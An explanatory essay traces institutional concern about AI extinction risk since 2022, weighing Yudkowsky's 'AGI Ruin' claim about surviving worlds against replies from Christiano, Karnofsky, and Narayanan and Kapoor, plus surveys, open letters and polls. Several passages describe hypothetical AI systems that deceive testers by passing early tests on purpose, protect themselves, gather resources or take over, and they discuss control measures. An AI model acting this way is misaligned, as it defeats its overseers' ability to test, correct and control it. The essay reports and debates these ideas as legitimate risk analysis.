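# Institutional concern about AI risk since 2022, and the claim that "this is not what a surviving world looks like"

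## What was said in June 2022, and what the world looked like then

Institutional concern about AI risk is the extent to which governments, companies and scientific bodies treat a catastrophe from artificial intelligence as a real possibility in what they say, fund and require of others. In mid-2022 such concern was limited and scattered. Since then, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have named human extinction as a risk, and governments have held summits, founded institutes to test AI models and passed laws. Meanwhile, the companies have raced each other to build more capable systems. People disagree about how much the new concern matters. One way to assess it is to compare it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark to his readers in June 2022 that the situation around them "is not what a surviving world looks like".

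Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, and by his own count had then worked on the problem for twenty-one years. The remark comes at the end of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay of 43 numbered items that he posted online and introduced as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". By a surviving world he means a possible civilization that still exists after either building superintelligence or choosing not to.

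AGI, in the title, stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, avoided the term in their 2025 book because people disagree so much about its meaning. They wrote instead about superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when it could do otherwise unnoticed. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time; in 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind were among them. A later UK Government paper, which sketches scenarios for 2030, notes that a frontier model could be disruptive or risky without being AGI.

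### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives dozens of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, but he traces most of the danger to the need to get alignment right on what he calls the "first critical try". Builders can notice and correct a mistake in a weak system, but a comparable mistake in a system strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody alive to correct it. Practice on weak systems helps only as far as its lessons carry over, and he expects many of them not to. For example, a system has to be quite capable before it can behave well in order to deceive its makers. If this is a typical problem of superintelligence, he reasons, then about half of the others will show up even later.

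He also sees a time limit, because other developers will catch up. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, and weaker ones will follow. This is also why he holds, in item 4, that nobody can simply decide not to build AGI. He thinks either the single try or the deadline alone would make the problem terrifying by historical standards.

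Yudkowsky does not call alignment insoluble. He expects that people would work out which ideas hold up if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would also accept a powerful AGI that did some decisive piece of engineering if its chance of killing a billion people were below 50%, which is a lower bar for success than readers tend to assume.

This argument needs a sharp line between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be a point of no return, and Kraus doubts that there is one. If capability rises gradually, each generation of systems might help to make the next one safe, and the outcome may not depend on a single try. But if Yudkowsky is right about the line, the outcome depends almost entirely on what people do before they reach it. That is presumably why his list of mostly technical difficulties ends with a judgement on the world at large.

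### Items 41 to 43

The last part of *AGI Ruin* opens with an imagined reader objecting that people are surely making progress, and that it must count for something that major organizations are "expressing Very Grave Concern" about how safe and ethical they are. Yudkowsky was therefore already thinking about institutional concern in 2022, and the closing items are his response to it. Before discussing surviving worlds, he dismisses most of the existing field of AI safety. He thinks its members pick problems on which they can appear to succeed, and writes that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

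In item 41, Yudkowsky argues that reading the list cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it unprompted. He is certain that some of his analysis is wrong, and he thinks that finding and fixing the errors would take the same ability. As far as he could tell, nobody else had shown it. He allows one hopeful explanation, that others knew all this but could not write it up clearly, though he doubts it. His health was poor and he had tried hard to replace himself, yet "it is still Eliezer Yudkowsky writing up this list", and he says that this is not what surviving worlds look like.

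Item 42 of Yudkowsky's list begins, "There's no plan." He writes that a surviving world would by this point have had a plan for decades, written down and not secret. In the actual world, he says, every candidate plan falls apart as soon as he looks at it, and most organizations have no plan because he hasn't taken the time to yell at them. He adds that only a few have noticed they should produce a pretend plan to look better.

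Item 43 contains the sentence about the surviving world and describes what such worlds do differently. They have plans, and they do not leave it to "one tired guy with health problems" to point out what could kill everyone. Key people there look for flaws in their own plans, while people here propose solutions and expect somebody else to refute them. Those worlds also started earlier, and half the people who were heading for string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. "Normal geniuses" there raise problems that might become lethal years later, and they get back either a plan for solving the problem or a reason why it should not arise. In our world, someone who raises such a problem gets "an uncomfortable shrug" and hears that everyone will have to wait for experimental evidence. On Yudkowsky's premises, waiting is fatal because nobody would survive the experiment that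 settled the question.

He writes that "a lot of those better worlds will die anyways" because the problem is hard to solve on a first try, but that they will die "with more dignity than this".

The word "dignity" refers back to a post of 1 April 2022. Kraus describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and called survival unattainable. The post used "dignity" in a half-technical sense, where a project earned it by raising humanity's odds of survival, even if they stayed close to zero. In December 2025, Kraus found the pessimism unchanged.

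### Governments, companies and scientists in mid-2022

The British government had expressed this worry in print before Yudkowsky posted his list. Its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 says, in one sentence near the end, that ministers take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The accompanying commitments were modest. The Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate departments' work on assessing long-term risk, such as finding out how much technical expertise the government had. Most of the surrounding chapter is about technical standards, overlaps between regulators and a market for checking AI systems.

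The emphasis was different ten months later, when the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed in a policy paper of 18 July 2022 that regulators should concentrate on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks". The paper did not withdraw the 2021 sentence, but a regulator who followed its advice would have found it hard to justify much work on a kind of AI that nobody had yet built.

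On 23 June 2022, a few weeks after the essay, US senators introduced a bill that ProPublica lists as the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. It directed the president to set up a committee across government agencies to assess threats to civilization. The bill's definition of these threats extends to human extinction. Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and, last, "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. It does not list AI separately. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee named AI when it announced that it had passed the bill, but as a technology that somebody might abuse. Yudkowsky fears a system that would be dangerous even if nobody abused it. The word "accidental" could cover that case, but the committee's summary emphasizes misuse.

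Yudkowsky complained in *AGI Ruin* that people who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety" led some of the largest research groups, and he named Facebook's. DeepMind's alignment team published its opinions on the essay's arguments on 12 August 2022, so at least one frontier developer employed people who thought they deserved an answer. There were few such people anywhere. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from about early 2023, puts OpenAI's scalable alignment team at roughly 7 researchers in a company of about 400. According to the essay, this was not OpenAI's fault, because the company would gladly have hired more but could not find them. Yudkowsky also thought little serious work was going on, but he saw the problem slightly differently, believing that most of the people already in the field were working on the wrong things.

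Scientists' views are better documented, because two surveys were under way that summer. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) emailed about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied between 12 June and 3 August. They gave probabilities for the long-run effect of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5% and the mean was 14%. Of the respondents, 48% put it at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at zero. The share who said society should give safety research more priority was 69%, up from 49% in 2016.

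These numbers are uncertain. Only 17% of those contacted replied, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more willing to do so. A separate group of respondents gave a median of 10% for extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, because humans fail to control AI. Another group gave 5% for the same outcomes from AI advances of any kind. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, and AI Impacts suggests that its higher number came from noise or from its more vivid description.

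Another result from the survey bears on item 43. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective will tend to protect itself and gather resources, and may wreck things that its makers forgot to specify. Of the respondents, 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet only 27% thought it more valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable. The combined forecast gave even odds of AI outdoing human workers at every task by 2059, so a researcher could consistently believe that the problem was serious and that it could wait. That position is close to the attitude Yudkowsky was complaining about.

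The other survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), polled people who work on language technology in May and June 2022. It had 327 respondents who had published recently in the field, about 5% of all those eligible. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed to a milder wording, so the figure may understate how many were seriously worried. Researchers in the field were split on AGI and knew that they were, with 58% saying that understanding it should be a significant priority. Only 17% believed that scaled-up versions of existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field.

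Worry was therefore fairly common among researchers in the summer when Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had one person who could write his list. His claim was narrower than saying that nobody else was afraid, and the surveys do not contradict it. They measured how likely people thought a disaster was, not whether anyone had worked out for themselves what would go wrong or what to do about it.

### The edition of May 2025

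MIRI keeps its own edition of the essay on its website and last updated it on 21 May 2025. A new preamble calls AGI "a lethally dangerous technology" and says this is now "a fairly commonly accepted view". It cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which hundreds of scientists endorsed, and a CNN story about a report commissioned by the US State Department. But it adds that many of the reasons why alignment is hard are not widely understood or respected "even among researchers raising alarms". MIRI says in a closing note that it abridged the final part, added material from another text and made various other edits. The table shows the changes that affect the claim about surviving worlds.

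| Passage | June 2022 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is a fairly commonly accepted view | Absent | Present |
| Item 41: one person is still writing the list | Present | Absent |
| Item 42: there is no plan | Present | Absent |
| The present situation is not what a surviving world looks like | Present | Present |
| Surviving worlds have plans, and key people look for flaws in their own | Present | Present |
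| Surviving worlds do not leave the warnings to "one tired guy" | Present | Absent |
| Many people there suggest lethal problems as ordinary work | Present | Absent |
| Surviving worlds started earlier | Present | Present |
| Would-be AGI builders take less care than bridge engineers | Absent | Present |
| Many better worlds die anyway | Present | Present |

The newer edition keeps the conclusion word for word, though it now opens by reporting wide agreement about the danger. It still describes surviving worlds as having plans, but it omits item 42, which contained the requirement that the plan be written and public. Anyone who wants to check the claim feature by feature therefore needs the 2022 wording.

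## What would count as a surviving world: five marks and the argument built on them

In the closing items of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complains about this world and describes better ones. His description includes five features that someone could look for. He set no thresholds for them, so the last column below is only an interpretation of his words.

| Mark | Yudkowsky's words in 2022 | What to look for |
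|---|---|---|
| A public written plan | "It is a written plan. The plan is not secret." | A published account of how humanity will get through the arrival of superintelligence, or avoid building it, with no hole that a critic finds at once |
| Many people raising lethal problems | "there's a lot of people suggesting those" | Researchers who point out new ways AI could kill everyone as an ordinary part of their job, without Yudkowsky prompting them |
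| Developers hunting for flaws in their own plans | "internal and real responsibility for finding flaws in their own plans" | The people who decide what to build try to break their own proposals |
| An early and large research effort | "Half the people going into string theory shifted into AI alignment instead" | Talent on the scale of a branch of physics, at work well before dangerous systems are close, and making real progress |
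| Answers before experiments force them | "either solution plans or a reason why that shouldn't happen" | A warning about a later danger gets a substantive answer, not a request to wait for data |

Two of the marks, the plan and the research effort, also include dates. If the dates are part of the test, the world had already failed in 2022, and nothing anyone has done since can change the result. It seems more useful to ask whether the plan and the research effort exist now, and to treat lateness as a separate disadvantage.

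The marks also depend on quality, which is hard to check. A plan with an obvious flaw does not count, and neither does a large research field that makes no progress. In item 40 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that funders cannot tell good alignment work from bad unless he supervises them closely. If he is the only competent judge, nobody else can check the marks. A fairer test is probably whether other capable critics quickly find a major flaw in a plan.

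He also has a specific kind of plan in mind. In items 6 and 7 he argues that whoever first has a usable AGI must perform a "pivotal act" with it, a step large enough to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take. A company's document about keeping its own models safe would not qualify, because a competitor could still destroy the world six months later. Much of the disagreement about surviving worlds is about whether anyone needs a plan this demanding.

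### Where summits, institutes and laws come in

None of the five marks is a government action. Governments could hold more international summits, pass more AI laws and set up more safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) without any of the marks appearing. Yudkowsky presumably leaves such actions out for the reason he gives in item 4. If all the powerful actors held back together, he says, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

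Government action can still matter to the claim if it helps produce one of the marks. A law could require developers to publish a plan, and public money could pay for alignment research. Testing by a safety institute is a more doubtful case, because a developer that hands over its model and waits for the result is still leaving somebody else to find the flaws. But the institute does help if the prospect of an outside test makes the developer search harder for its own mistakes.

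Rising concern can also be evidence in its own right. Perhaps worlds whose governments hold summits on AI survive more often than worlds whose governments ignore it, even though Yudkowsky never listed summits among the marks. That is reasonable to believe, but it needs a separate argument, and it doesn't show that any of the marks is present.

### The argument

Yudkowsky never sets his reasoning out in steps, but it appears to go like this:

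1. Worlds that survive show these marks by this stage.
2. Our world does not show them.
3. So our world is probably not one that survives.

Most of what has happened since 2022 bears on whether our world lacks the marks. But if a world can survive without them, their absence from ours is weak evidence that it won't survive.

The idea of a "first critical try" supports the opening premise. In item 37, Yudkowsky describes how fields normally learn. Optimistic newcomers attack a problem, fail, and become the cynical veterans who warn the next newcomers. He cites the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 and expected a significant advance in AI from one summer's work. Their mistake did little harm. If the first major failure kills everyone, nobody survives to become a veteran, so people have to adopt the veterans' pessimism before they have experienced such a failure.

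Three of the marks follow fairly directly from this. If people cannot learn of the fatal flaw by failing, they have to reason their way to it, which requires a plan to criticise, a habit of criticising it and a willingness to respond to warnings before the data arrive. The large, early research effort follows more from the deadline. The requirement that the plan be public has the weakest support, since a secret plan could in principle work, although fewer people would be able to notice its flaws.

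### Necessary, sufficient, or evidence

The opening premise could mean that the marks are necessary for survival. Yudkowsky's wording is closest to this, since he writes that the worlds that survive "have plans", without adding "usually". On this reading, a world missing even one mark won't survive, and a single world that survived without a plan would refute him. He probably doesn't hold the premise so strictly, since he allows in item 41 for a "positive model violation", a lucky way for his picture to be wrong.

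The claim could also mean that any world with all five marks survives. Yudkowsky denies this, since he expects humanity to die out in many of the better worlds anyway. Even if all five marks had appeared by 2026, his view would not imply that humanity was safe.

Alternatively, the marks could be evidence, meaning that they are more common among worlds that survive than among worlds that don't. This version is the easiest to defend, and it fits the word "probably" in the conclusion. It also allows partial marks, summits and laws to count for something. But the strength of the argument then depends on how much more common the marks are among surviving worlds, which nobody knows.

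### Working it through with invented numbers

The evidential version has a simple arithmetic. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance of survival is 0.2 / 0.8, or odds of 0.25. A sign changes the odds according to its likelihood ratio, which is how often surviving worlds show the sign divided by how often the other worlds do:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

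The numbers in this example are invented. If the chance of survival starts at 20%, the odds are 0.25. If 60% of surviving worlds have safety institutes by this stage and 30% of the others do, institutes are twice as likely in surviving worlds. Seeing them therefore doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a 33% chance.

Next, suppose that 80% of surviving worlds have a public written plan by now, against 50% of the others. Our world has none, which is true of 20% of surviving worlds and 50% of the others, a ratio of 0.4. That lowers the odds of survival from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance to 17%, slightly below where it started, even though the earlier good sign had raised it.

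These figures also illustrate the structure of Yudkowsky's view, in which having a mark is mildly encouraging and lacking it is bad. This holds if most surviving worlds have the mark and many doomed worlds do too. Finding a plan would have had a ratio of 80 to 50, or 1.6, and would have raised the chance of survival from 20% to only 29%. Finding none lowers it to 9%. If the 80% were 100%, the ratio for a missing plan would be zero, and so would the chance of survival. That is the strict reading, on which the mark is necessary.

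The five marks may all be missing for a single reason, and then multiplying the odds by 0.4 for each one overstates the evidence. Perhaps developers are in a hurry, and people in a hurry write no plans, don't look for flaws and dismiss warnings. Multiplying for all five lowers the odds from 0.25 to about 0.0026, or roughly a quarter of one percent. But if hurry always removes all five together, the other four missing marks add no evidence beyond the first, and the chance is 9%. The correct ratio for a second missing mark is the one that holds among worlds already missing the first, and that may be close to 1.

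Optimists can make the same mistake. Suppose one famous chatbot frightens politicians, who then hold a summit, found an institute and pass a law. Someone who gives each of these a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplies them will raise their estimate from 20% to 67%. If the three always come together, they are one piece of evidence, and the estimate should rise only to 33%.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure any of the ratios. An insurer can count car accidents, but nobody has a sample of worlds that built superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a grounded probability needs either a set of similar past events or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. Forecasters' estimates are therefore personal judgements,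 and they often differ by orders of magnitude. This counts equally against Yudkowsky's confidence and the belief that a summit has doubled humanity's chances. The arithmetic can only show what a person would have to believe to reach a given conclusion.

### Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

We have no other worlds to compare with ours, so the nearest substitute is other dangers this world has faced. When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, no government had published a plan for living with nuclear weapons. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union did not accept it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968. Humanity has nevertheless survived for 81 years, so in that case survival has not so far required a public plan at the moment of danger. This evidence is limited because the danger remains and because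 only survivors can draw lessons from it.

Countries did build much of what a plan would have contained, but only afterwards. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor list what this took: an international inspection agency, the treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think the effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, and they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI.

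The history of the ozone layer gives Yudkowsky's premise more support. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Some rules came from reasoning about a danger that nobody had yet seen in full, which roughly meets the mark about early answers. But the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required countries to cut production, came in 1987, after the discovery. The hole also surprised scientists, who had expected a more gradual thinning.

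Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that in both cases people could correct their mistakes after a failure. The ozone hole did not kill the people who discovered it, and the layer is slowly recovering. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides in 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. A world can get by without a plan if it survives its early errors, but Yudkowsky's main argument is that it won't survive early errors with superintelligence.

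But this reply makes the premise depend entirely on the first critical try, and it rules out nearly all of history as a test. One small part of nuclear history does qualify. Before exploding the first bomb, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they concluded from the physics that it would not. As in Yudkowsky's better worlds, capable people raised a lethal problem as part of their job and got an answer before the experiment. This was an easier case than alignment, because the relevant physics was already known and the answer was reassuring.

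Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. In their 2025 essay, which sets military AI aside, they say AI accidents should be compared to nuclear power accidents. Countries never raced recklessly to build nuclear power stations, because the harm from an accident falls mostly on the country where it happens, and public backlash was strong enough to hold the industry back. The comparison holds only if the harm from an AI accident also stays local, which Yudkowsky denies.

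### Christiano's reply: learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published the best-known reply to Yudkowsky's list later in June 2022. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) contains 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. In the 26th disagreement, he says he doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky is looking for. He doubts that Yudkowsky has an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in the real world, and sees no particular reason to defer to him about it.

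Christiano warns that he states his disagreements mostly without argument, and here he gives no example of a successful plan, so the case has to come from the rest of his list. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from earlier failures. He says researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failure, unanswered theoretical questions, and standards for understanding a model's inner workings that they could not yet meet. He thinks they can study even deception in advance. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capability gradually rises, so that no single large leap separates safe systems from dangerous ones. And he expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

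If that is right, a plan is something people revise as they go, and it need not end in a pivotal act. Christiano thinks aligned systems could lower the risk in several ways at once, such as by advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating how dangerous unaligned systems are.

But he concedes that no plan that existed in 2022 had a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration, and that if the problem turned out to be severe and arrived quickly, "it would be better if we had a clearer plan further in advance". He agrees that people usually fix technical problems after being confronted with their failures, and that this may not happen in time, because companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. He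 therefore accepts that the lack of a plan is a bad sign, but does not think a surviving world must have one.

Christiano also gives a reason to care about institutions that Yudkowsky doesn't share. He says that the absence of pressure from reality makes "the institutional problem vastly harder" but has much less effect on the scientific one. If he is right that researchers can probably learn what they need to through ordinary work, and that the main danger is people pushing ahead without waiting for them, then a government able to make people wait is worth a lot. For Yudkowsky, the same government would still have no solution to wait for. People who disagree about whether a summit or a law is good news may really be disagreeing about whether waiting would produce a solution.

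Christiano disputes Yudkowsky's facts on the mark about many people raising lethal problems. He says that an ARC report on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. About half of the ten, he says, don't overlap with Yudkowsky's. If so, Yudkowsky was not the only person doing this work in 2022. But a handful of researchers is still far fewer than "a lot of people", and Christiano agrees that relatively few were working effectively on the problems that matter most.

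That summer, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team reviewed the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), which places item 42, on the missing plan, among the points they disagreed with most. They wrote that the kind of plan they took Yudkowsky to have in mind "does not seem necessary for a world to survive". They disagreed with each other about items 41 and 43. They mostly accepted the point about the critical try, though some called it misleading for the reason Christiano gives. These were personal opinions, and all eight worked for one of the developers whose lack of a plan was at issue. Still, their responses suggest that a person can accept most of Yudkowsky's technical worries and reject his view of surviving worlds.

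### Karnofsky: success without dignity

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest argument that a badly prepared world might survive. The title comes from Yudkowsky's phrase about dying with dignity. Karnofsky imagines a "minimal-dignity" future in which the communities and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow and produce no very surprising insights. This nearly assumes that the large research effort never happens, yet he still puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%.

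His story has two stages. The first is to get AI systems of roughly human ability that are safe to use. He thinks this could be easy or fiendishly hard, depending largely on how training goes. It helps if the people grading a system's behaviour grade it accurately and check each step, because a system judged only on results has more room to learn deception. Some fairly simple precautions might also work. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, or attack their own models intensively before release, partly to avoid lawsuits.

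The next stage is to stop anyone from deploying something worse. By then, in Karnofsky's story, safe systems far outnumber dangerous ones and can do a lot of work. They might find a cheap alignment method that others adopt, or demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that governments set and enforce standards. They might also patch security holes well enough for people to contain even very capable systems.

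He considers three main objections: that AI might quickly pass human level before anyone could use the safe systems, that human-level ability might come with misaligned ambitions, and that a few rogue systems might do fatal damage even when heavily outnumbered. He finds each one plausible but less than 50% likely. He sensibly doesn't multiply the probabilities, since the objections may well share causes.

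The story rests on a view about the burden of proof. Karnofsky reasons that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, so anyone who calls it nearly certain has to make the case, and "luck could be enough" should be the default. He adds that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close, and that a bed net with gaping holes may still prevent malaria. His examples of such ventures include the eradication of smallpox and whatever has prevented any nuclear detonation other than tests since 1945.

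The smallpox and nuclear examples are open to the same reply as before, that people had many chances to correct their mistakes. The two-stage story is stronger because it lets people make and fix mistakes with AI itself before everything is at stake. But it depends on conditions that can change. Karnofsky took comfort that the leading models of early 2023 had gone through very little reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results. He guessed that this would get worse, and it did as developers came to rely on such training much more heavily.

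His conclusion is more modest than it may sound. He says he doesn't want anyone to relax and that every improvement helps the odds. A chance above 10% without much of a research effort contradicts the idea that the marks are necessary, but it is compatible with their being strong evidence. Someone who starts from the invented 20% and lowers it for a missing plan gets 9%, which is close to 10%.

He has since become more hopeful about the outcome, but he thinks no better of the world's conduct. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a later interview, Karnofsky gives roughly even odds of things going well even if people remain reckless, though that may not be quite the same as avoiding a takeover. The chapter titles in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* include the phrases "about as badly as possible", on how the world is handling AGI, and "how we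 could win despite being stupid".

### Narayanan and Kapoor: no critical try

Christiano and Karnofsky both think an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI that makes a special plan seem necessary. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They call AI a normal technology, but they don't mean it is unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too.

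Part of their argument is that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, and that organisations adopt new methods slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. People learn from failures like that before they hand over more responsibility. If AI reaches important decisions only through many small steps of this kind, there is no single critical try.

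Another part concerns power. Yudkowsky assumes that a sufficiently capable system will be able to take whatever power it wants, so the outcome depends entirely on what it wants. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They point to ordinary tools from other kinds of engineering, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and rules that give each program only the access it needs. They say control is much more tractable if, as they believe, AI does not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. Someone who expects superintelligence therefore has less reason to be reassured.

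Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to find out. They argue that a robot so literal that it stole the paperclips it was told to fetch would fail long before anyone trusted it with more. Yudkowsky would answer that a system able to deceive its testers would pass the early tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem" and expect AI to help people detect it. The central disagreement is probably whether testers can keep catching deception as systems improve. The gradual approach works if they can, but otherwise a record of passed tests is very weak evidence of safety.

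In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes most of the supporting claims. It rejects the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict limits hold back its progress, and that control without alignment is enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a kind of plan, though not one for surviving superintelligence. They want governments to act now to build resilience, so that society can absorb many kinds of shocks. Their examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They admit that some of their advice, such as encouraging the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong, and they want policymakers to be readier to change course.

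It also gives the world a different standard to meet. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of people's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor were less optimistic in the May 2026 essay. They wrote that resilience takes investment and planning, that the US government's record on it was "underwhelming", and that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They warned that if policymakers did not invest heavily in resilience, they would end up having to impose harsher and less effective restrictions.

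## Who now says AI could cause extinction, and what moved them

Two of the five marks concern warnings: whether many people raise problems that could kill everyone, and whether they get an answer before an experiment forces one. Headlines are a poor guide to either, because people may keep quiet about their belief that AI might cause extinction, or voice it and act no differently. In surveys from mid-2022, a sizeable share of researchers held this belief. Few of the people running AI companies or governments were voicing it in public at the time, though that changed within a year.

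### Two public texts in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilization, but they did not use the word "extinction". According to Fortune (2023), more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The count later passed 31,000.

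The letter proposed that labs and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Governments would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power and pay for technical safety research. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research. No leading lab paused, and less than four months after the letter Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

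The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (30 May 2023), is a single sentence. Its signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on AI, and with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Bill Gates, a US congressman and several professors at Chinese institutions also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

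The sentence leaves out nearly everything that people argue about, including cause, timing, probability and policy. One signer could have been thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus and another of a system that nobody can switch off. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. After May 2023, worried researchers had much less reason to fear looking like cranks.

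### Researchers' estimates hardly moved

Surveys suggest that the researchers who build AI had become more willing to speak about extinction risk, but not much more worried about it. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked about extinction in several ways, including how likely they thought it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who got this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts had found the same median in 2022 when it asked about AI advances of any kind.

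Both surveys also asked about the long-run effect of AI that can outperform people at every task. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the 2023 figure at 38%. Far more people answered in 2023, and the mix of respondents may have been different, so the fall may not mean much. But there is no sign that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the typical researcher more worried.

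The 2023 answers are now old, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses them to represent human experts. For that paper, researchers asked 241 language models the same question. The models' typical answer, about 10%, probably reflects what people have written on the subject more than any insight into it.

Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5%, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend. Some of the best-known figures in the field also give estimates well above the median researcher's. In 2023, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%.

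### The public's concern dipped and came back

The polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults in April 2023 how concerned they were, if at all, by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov 2023). It asked the same question again that November (YouGov 2023), and then asked smaller samples that MarketingProfs and YouGov (2025) describe.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
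|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |

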